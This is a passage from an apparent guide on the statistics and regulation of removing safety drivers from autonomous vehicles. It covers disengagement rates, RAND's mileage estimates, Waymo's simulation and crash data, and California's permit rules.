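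Suppose version 8 has 40 takeovers in 20,000 miles and version 9 has 30 over the same distance. Version 9's observed rate is 25% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% lower to 20% higher. With ten times the miles and the same rates, the counts would be 400 and 300, and the interval would run from 35% lower to 13% lower. A small programme may therefore not be able to detect a modest improvement before the next version is ready.

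The comparison also depends on drivers catching the same share of errors in both periods. If they catch 90% with version 8 and 70% with version 9, takeovers will fall by 22% even if the car makes just as many errors. The staged drills described earlier can reveal such a decline, so a programme should run them with each major version and, where possible, have the same drivers alternate between versions.

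Some companies try to count only the disengagements relevant to safety. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles and combines actual contacts with disengagements that would have led to contact in a simulation. This measure reflects safety better than a count of all takeovers, but it depends on the accuracy of the simulation and leaves out near misses like Koopman's pedestrian. A programme that uses it should also report how close the simulated near misses came to contact.

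If a programme changes its instructions to drivers, its routes or its counting rule, it should start a new series of disengagement rates. When the counting rule has changed, recounting earlier events from the internal log under the new rule shows how much of any jump in the rate came from the change in counting.

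## Deciding when the operator can be removed

A low disengagement rate does not show that a vehicle is safe without its operator, because it doesn't measure how many crashes the operator prevented. Suppose a test car has one disengagement per 20,000 miles. If one takeover in ten prevented a crash, the car would crash about once per 200,000 miles on its own. If one in a hundred did, it would crash about once per 2 million miles. American drivers had one reported crash per 526,000 miles in 2013, based on figures in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), so the car could be much worse than a human driver or much better.

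Whoever decides whether to remove the operator has to estimate what would have happened if the operator had not taken over during testing. They also have to judge the risk of crashes so rare that a test fleet may never have one.

### The miles needed to measure rare crashes

Kalra and Paddock, writing for the research organisation RAND, asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Their formula amounts to the rule of three, described earlier, which gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

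3 ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Assessing less severe outcomes takes far less driving.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | About 2 months |
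| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | Under 4 weeks |

These are minimum distances, because they assume a perfect record. A single death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. To measure a fatality rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars about 400 years.

Miles driven with a safety driver on board are even weaker evidence that the car is safe on its own. If safety drivers prevent 90% of the fatal crashes the car would otherwise have, 275 million supervised miles without a death show only that the car alone would cause fewer than about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate. Showing that the car alone matches the human rate would take 2.75 billion supervised miles without a death.

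Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. A developer that updates its software every few weeks can argue that each version is at least as good as the last, but it needs evidence other than mileage to support that argument.

The mileage needed also depends on which human drivers the fleet is compared with. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026). A fleet would need 8.4 times as many miles without a fatal crash to show that it matches Boston's drivers as to show that it matches Memphis's.

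Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough before its release. People also disagree about how safe a car needs to be. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that cars that go into service early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a crash by an unfinished car could turn the public against the whole industry.

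### Replaying a takeover without the operator

Counterfactual simulation gets more information out of each test mile by estimating what the operator prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes the method that Waymo used in 2020:

1. Replay the scene up to the takeover, using the car's recorded position, speed, acceleration and sensor data.
2. Remove the intervention and let the driving software carry on. Waymo used the version that was in the car that day, because a newer one might already have learned from the event.
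3. Check whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user's recorded path.
4. If it does, replace that recorded path with a model of how the person would have responded to the simulated car.
5. Check again for contact, and estimate the likely injuries from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The fourth step is necessary because other people reacted to what the car actually did. Suppose the system starts slowing for a pedestrian beside a crosswalk, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again. The driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car keeps slowing while the car behind follows its recorded path, the replay shows a collision that an ordinary driver would have avoided.

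The study covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in the Phoenix area in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles there between January 2019 and September 2020. It counts every contact, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Injury possible, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
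| Injury possible, airbag deployed in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Waymo estimated that the cars would have had 47 contacts without safety drivers. Of these, 29 were simulated, but two of the 29 were based on real collisions that would have been worse without the driver. The cars therefore had 20 real contacts, fewer than half the estimate.

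The supervised record is also misleading about the kinds of crash to expect. Fourteen of the 16 rear-end contacts really happened, mostly because another driver ran into a stopped or slowing Waymo, which a safety driver can do little about. But 14 of the 15 contacts between turning or crossing vehicles happened only in simulation. These tend to be more serious, and someone who read only the crash reports would think they almost never happen.

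Even with the simulated contacts included, 6.1 million miles is too short a distance to draw conclusions about severe crashes, as the study itself states. A count of zero severe crashes over that distance gives an upper bound on their rate of about one per 2 million miles.

### How far to trust the simulated outcomes

The method's main weakness is that it relies on assumptions about how other people would have behaved. In one of the most serious simulated events, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would have done nothing to avoid the collision. That is plausible, but if the driver had swerved at the last moment, the event would not have been counted.

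Errors in the other direction, where the simulation misses a contact, are harder to detect. Waymo's models gave one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers' reaction times vary. The study found 27 contacts by simulation alone, and more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so there must have been over 27,000 disengagements. If one in a thousand of these would have ended in a collision had a real driver reacted more slowly or been distracted, the study missed about another 27 contacts. The true number is probably lower, since most disengagements were routine, but a model with a fixed response can't reveal it.

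The simulations also stop at the first impact. In the crash records Waymo consulted, about 5% of fatal collisions between vehicles involved a later impact that was worse than the first.

Waymo calibrated its models on recorded human collisions and near-collisions, but the study gives no figures for how accurately they predict what people do. A programme can test its own models on near misses in which nobody took over. Engineers start the simulation a few seconds before the near miss, hide what the other road users did next, and compare the model's prediction with the recording. They should also simulate each takeover with many reaction times and report a probability of contact, such as 30 in 100 runs, which is more informative to a manager than "no contact".

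### California's conditions for driverless testing

California requires a minimum distance with a safety driver before a company can apply to test without one. The California DMV's 2026 rules set these minimums for miles in automated mode on public roads:

| Vehicle | First driverless permit | Later change to the permit |
|---|---|---|
| Most vehicles | 50,000 miles | 25,000 miles |
| Low-speed vehicles (top speed over 20 and up to 25 mph) | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
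| Heavy-duty trucks | 500,000 miles, up to 400,000 of them outside California | 250,000 miles, up to 200,000 of them outside California |

The miles must cover the whole operational design domain. The third column applies when a company wants to add new areas, road types, hours or vehicle models, to lift a restriction such as one on bad weather, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph.

The application must list the vehicles' test miles and the previous year's system failures, crashes and hard braking. The company must certify that the system is Level 4 or 5 and explain how the vehicle will reach a minimal risk condition, and how it will stop if it can't reach one. The department also requires a safety case showing that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case must cover faults in components, hazards that arise when everything works as designed, artificial intelligence,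 cybersecurity and day-to-day operations.

The mileage threshold is a weak test by itself. At the 2013 crash rate, an average American driver would have a 91% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a reported crash, and a driver who crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance. Having a safety driver on board makes a clean record more likely. For trucks, 500,000 miles without a crash put the upper bound on the crash rate at one per 167,000 miles.

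The rules set no maximum number of failures and do not require the company to drive all the miles with the same software version. The mileage threshold does ensure that the system has driven in the ordinary conditions of its routes, that common faults have had a chance to appear, and that the company has records from real driving to put in its safety case. The department judges safety from that case and can refuse a permit if it finds the risk unreasonable.

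### The crash record of driverless cars

The best evidence about driving without an operator comes from companies that already do it. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares these cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

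| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo takes the human figures from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury benchmark, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

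Researchers at IIHS, which studies road safety for the insurance industry, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

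The judgements were subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each, and they counted doubtful cases against the automated cars. The results varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. The study recorded three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers. Nearly half of the crashed cars were empty, which partly explains why so few crashes caused injuries.

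The two studies also use very different benchmarks for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the insurance study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and concentrates on the busier streets that its cars use, whereas the insurance study averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's current overall rate of 0.67 is 55% lower than the insurance study's overall human rate of 1.49. This is only a rough check because the years and definitions differ, but it suggests that the advantage is real and that its size depends heavily on the benchmark.

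Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver may be distracted or driving an old car, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Teoh and colleagues accept that a vehicle with a lower crash rate than human drivers is not necessarily "safe", but regard the average driver as a legitimate comparison. That comparison is the relevant one for the public, since a robotaxi ride usually replaces a ride with an ordinary driver. A company that wants to know how good its software is should also compare it with sober, attentive drivers in new cars.

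Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they do not meet the conditions of their calculation, because the software changed repeatedly and the record includes at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then struck and killed the rider, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 news report. Waymo may not have been at fault, but the benchmark for human drivers also includes deaths of that kind.

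Nobody could have predicted the safety record of Waymo's driverless cars from the test data. The eight airbag-level contacts in the 2020 study amount to 1.3 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.6. Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.32, so the test data were consistent with a car anywhere from half to twice as dangerous as a human driver. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix have since averaged 0.30 per million miles. Six years of development separate the two figures, so the gap doesn't show whether the study's simulations were too pessimistic.

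Another developer can't use Waymo's record to justify removing its own operators, because that record covers only Waymo's system on the streets where Waymo operates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, partly because companies don't have to report their driverless mileage.

### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

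In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Under state rules, the term means that a severe injury is substantially likely if the department waits to finish its investigation before acting. Fortune reported that month that several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

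A falling injury rate could not have revealed this problem, because a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything isn't counted as a crash, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Waymo had also paused freeway rides in May to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data at the time showed no Waymo crashes connected with freeway construction in Phoenix.

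The department had good reason to act before someone was hurt. Road workers are the people most at risk from a car in a closed lane, and an average over millions of ordinary miles is almost no evidence of their safety. The ban could make roads more dangerous if some riders switch to human drivers who crash more often, but showing this would require a comparison of crash rates on freeways, which Waymo's published analysis doesn't include.

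The same gap exists on city streets. In July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews, according to an opinion article in Streetsblog. A programme should count how often its cars enter a closed road, disobey a person directing traffic or block an emergency vehicle, and divide by the number of times they encountered such situations. Three errors in 60 road closures is an alarming rate, even if the fleet drove a million miles over the same period.

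### Who can stop the vehicle afterwards

Once the operator has gone, four parties can still stop the vehicle, but none of them does the whole of the operator's job.

| Who | Means of stopping it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The automated driving system | Braking, or reaching a minimal risk condition | It can't respond to a hazard it has missed |
| Remote staff | A command over the radio link | They must notice the problem first, and the link may be slow or down |
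| Riders | A stop control, if the vehicle has one, or a call to remote staff | They may be asleep, and many cars drive empty |
| Emergency responders | A call to remote staff, or an override if the vehicle has one | They usually arrive after the problem has begun |

California's driverless testing rules focus on remote staff and emergency responders. The company must continuously monitor the vehicle and its communication link, and explain what happens if the link fails. Since July 2026, companies with vehicles under 10,001 pounds have also had to provide an emergency telephone line that staff answer within 30 seconds. Those staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, it must send the instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

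These powers suit a car blocking a fire engine. They can't prevent a collision that is seconds away, since a car at 45 mph covers 600 metres in the 30 seconds allowed for answering the telephone. The conditions for a driverless permit require a way for passengers to talk to remote staff but do not list a passenger stop button. A following car, like those Tesla used in Austin, helps only if its crew can send a stop command in time.

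Once the operator is gone, nobody in the vehicle can notice within a second or two that the system has missed something. Before removing the operator, a developer should find out what else would catch such an error. A separate emergency braking system with its own sensors might. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggest that such a system can work if the developer leaves it on.

Remote staff also need limits on what they can order. According to the Streetsblog article, regulators should know which actions a remote helper can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw the authority. This is sensible, since Tesla's remote operators have driven cars into fixed objects.

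### Removing the operator in stages

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes five stages of permits, from testing with a safety driver to full driverless service. Each stage limits the number of vehicles, the area, the hours, the speed, the types of road and the weather. A company moves up if it meets standards for crashes, obstructed emergency crews, unplanned stops, disengagements and vehicles that staff had to retrieve, and can drop back if it doesn't. The authority tested the framework on invented data because companies did not report enough real data, and the framework's thresholds are placeholders.

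The framework separates managing risk, which means limiting how much danger the public faces, from proving safety statistically. This is useful because a programme can do the first long before it can do the second. It can cap the driverless miles in each stage:

miles allowed = accepted chance of a severe crash ÷ upper bound on the severe crash rate

No severe contact occurred, real or simulated, in 6.1 million miles, so the upper bound on the rate is about one per 2 million miles. Any errors in the simulations also affect this bound. At that rate, a programme that accepts at most a 1% chance of a severe crash in its first driverless stage could drive about 20,000 miles before stopping to review. For Waymo's 65,000 early driverless miles, the chance would be up to about 3%. The company should tell the regulator openly what chance it accepts, because the decision affects other people's safety.

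A reasonable order for a first removal would be:

1. Fix the software version, the routes and the operating conditions, and write down the pass marks before collecting the results.
2. Drive those routes with safety drivers. Replay every takeover, review video for hazards that nobody caught, and use staged drills to estimate how many the drivers miss.
3. On a closed track, cut the radio link, freeze the driving computer, and have police officers and road workers direct the car by hand.
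4. Send out a few cars without passengers, in daylight and at low speed, with one remote employee watching each car.
5. Carry passengers, then relax one limit at a time, so that engineers can tell which change caused any new problem.

Driving 20,000 miles without a severe crash in the fourth stage would prove little about the risk of one. It would show whether cars get stuck, whether responders can reach the staff, and whether the simulations were realistic. If the replays predicted two contacts over that distance and the cars had seven, chance would be a poor explanation, because a count that high would occur less than 1% of the time if the prediction were right.

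Some findings should put the operator back at once, even if nobody has been hurt:

- the system fails to detect or respond to a person, a vehicle or a closed road
- a stop command fails, or the delay on the remote link exceeds the maximum in the safety case
- a fault returns after the company has said that it fixed it
- contacts clearly exceed the number the simulations predicted
- the company changes the software, sensors or routes in a way that its evidence doesn't cover

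If engineers know the cause of a problem and can keep driverless cars out of the conditions that trigger it, such as freeways or construction zones, the operator may need to return only for those conditions. If they don't know the cause, the operator should return to every car with the same software. California's testing rules give the Department of Motor Vehicles similar choices. It can restrict the fleet size, area or hours, or require a test driver or support staff on board, and it lifts the restriction once the company shows with data that it has dealt with the problem.

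A company that removes the operator must also be physically able to bring one back. California requires a company to keep its permit for testing with a safety driver for as long as it holds a driverless permit, but the first permit is of little use if none of the company's vehicles have steering wheels. A developer of vehicles without steering wheels should keep some vehicles with full controls and enough trained safety drivers to operate them.
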